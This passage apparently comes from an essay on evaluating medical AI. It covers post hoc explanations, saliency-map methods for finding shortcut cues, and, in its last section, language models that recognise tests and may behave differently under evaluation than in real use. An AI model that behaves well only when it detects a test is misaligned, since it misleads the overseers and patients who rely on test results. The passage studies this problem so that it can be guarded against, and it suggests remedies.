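Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about similar networks. When they retrained one to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong. But the wrong board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had kept about as much of the board as it needed for its original task. The two findings are compatible, because a network can rely on an internal picture for one task and be unable to use it for another. The first kind of test matters more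 to a hospital that wants to use a classifier only for the task it was trained on, and the second matters more if the hospital plans to adapt it for a new purpose.

### Explanations produced after the fact

Most explanations that doctors see come from separate software that runs after the prediction. Some produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Other software fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs and uses that model to explain them.

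In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object that such an explanation is only a rationalisation. The simple model can reproduce the classifier's outputs without reproducing how the classifier reached them, and a doctor who reads the explanation may gain only an illusion of understanding. They also point out that two similar patients can get quite different explanations.

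An approximation can predict a classifier accurately and still be wrong about how it works. Suppose a classifier flags every X-ray that has a certain marker in the corner and no others. Of 50 X-rays with a white patch, 48 have the marker, and of 50 without a patch, two have it. The rule "it flags white patches" then matches the classifier on 96 of the 100 X-rays. Two of the four mismatches are patients whose X-rays the classifier flags although they show no patch. The radiologist's patient would be one of these, so the explanation would be wrong in the kind of case where the radiologist needs it.

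*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a system's reasoning but argues that they are still useful. They can improve users' practical understanding of a system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions.

Babic and colleagues are right that an explanation of this kind is poor evidence that a particular label is correct. The defence is more convincing if doctors treat explanations as leads to check. A map that highlights a marker in the corner gives the radiologist a specific suspicion, which someone can test by covering the marker and rerunning the classifier. A map that highlights the lung offers little reassurance, because the network might be responding to something there other than the disease. Researchers need experiments to find out whether explanations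 make doctors more accurate, and the answer may differ from one kind of explanation to another.

Achara and colleagues tried to make saliency maps more reliable by comparing many of them. To check whether a network uses signs of a patient's sex to diagnose disease, they train a second network to make the diagnosis from data balanced by sex, and a third to recognise sex. For each network, they rank image regions by their average importance across all the test images. If the first network's ranking resembles that of the sex-recognising network, the two may be using the same cues. On chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces, the method's scores reflected how strongly sex and the label were linked in the training data. Reducing the influence of the suspect regions also improved results for the group that had fared worst.

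The method can find cues that no human can see, which is an advantage over looking at maps one at a time. But someone has to suspect an attribute, such as sex, and have labels for it before using the method. A match between two rankings is also only a correlation, so it too is best used to decide which inputs to alter.

### Systems that can recognise a test

All these checks assume that a system treats a test case as it would treat a real one. That assumption is safe for an X-ray classifier, because an image contains no sign of whether anyone will score the answer. It is less safe for a language model, which reads instructions and background information and may notice that a situation looks artificial. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of test cases,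 that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A system can consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if it does behave differently, the change from testing to real use is itself a distribution shift. Suppose a system detects every test, and answers correctly 98% of the time in tests but 80% of the time in real use. More tests would make the 98% estimate more precise without revealing the lower accuracy users get. Testing at another hospital would not help either, because the system would detect that test too, just as an external test cannot expose a classifier's reliance on chest drains if every hospital uses them.

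Altering the input is still useful here, because researchers can add or remove signs that a case is a test and see whether the answers change, but they may not know all the signs. A hospital can avoid this problem by scoring a random sample of real cases after the system has answered them, as weather centres compare their forecasts with the weather that followed. This works for common decisions whose outcomes soon become known. It is much less useful for judging how a system would behave in a rare emergency, where the hospital may have only staged cases to score.
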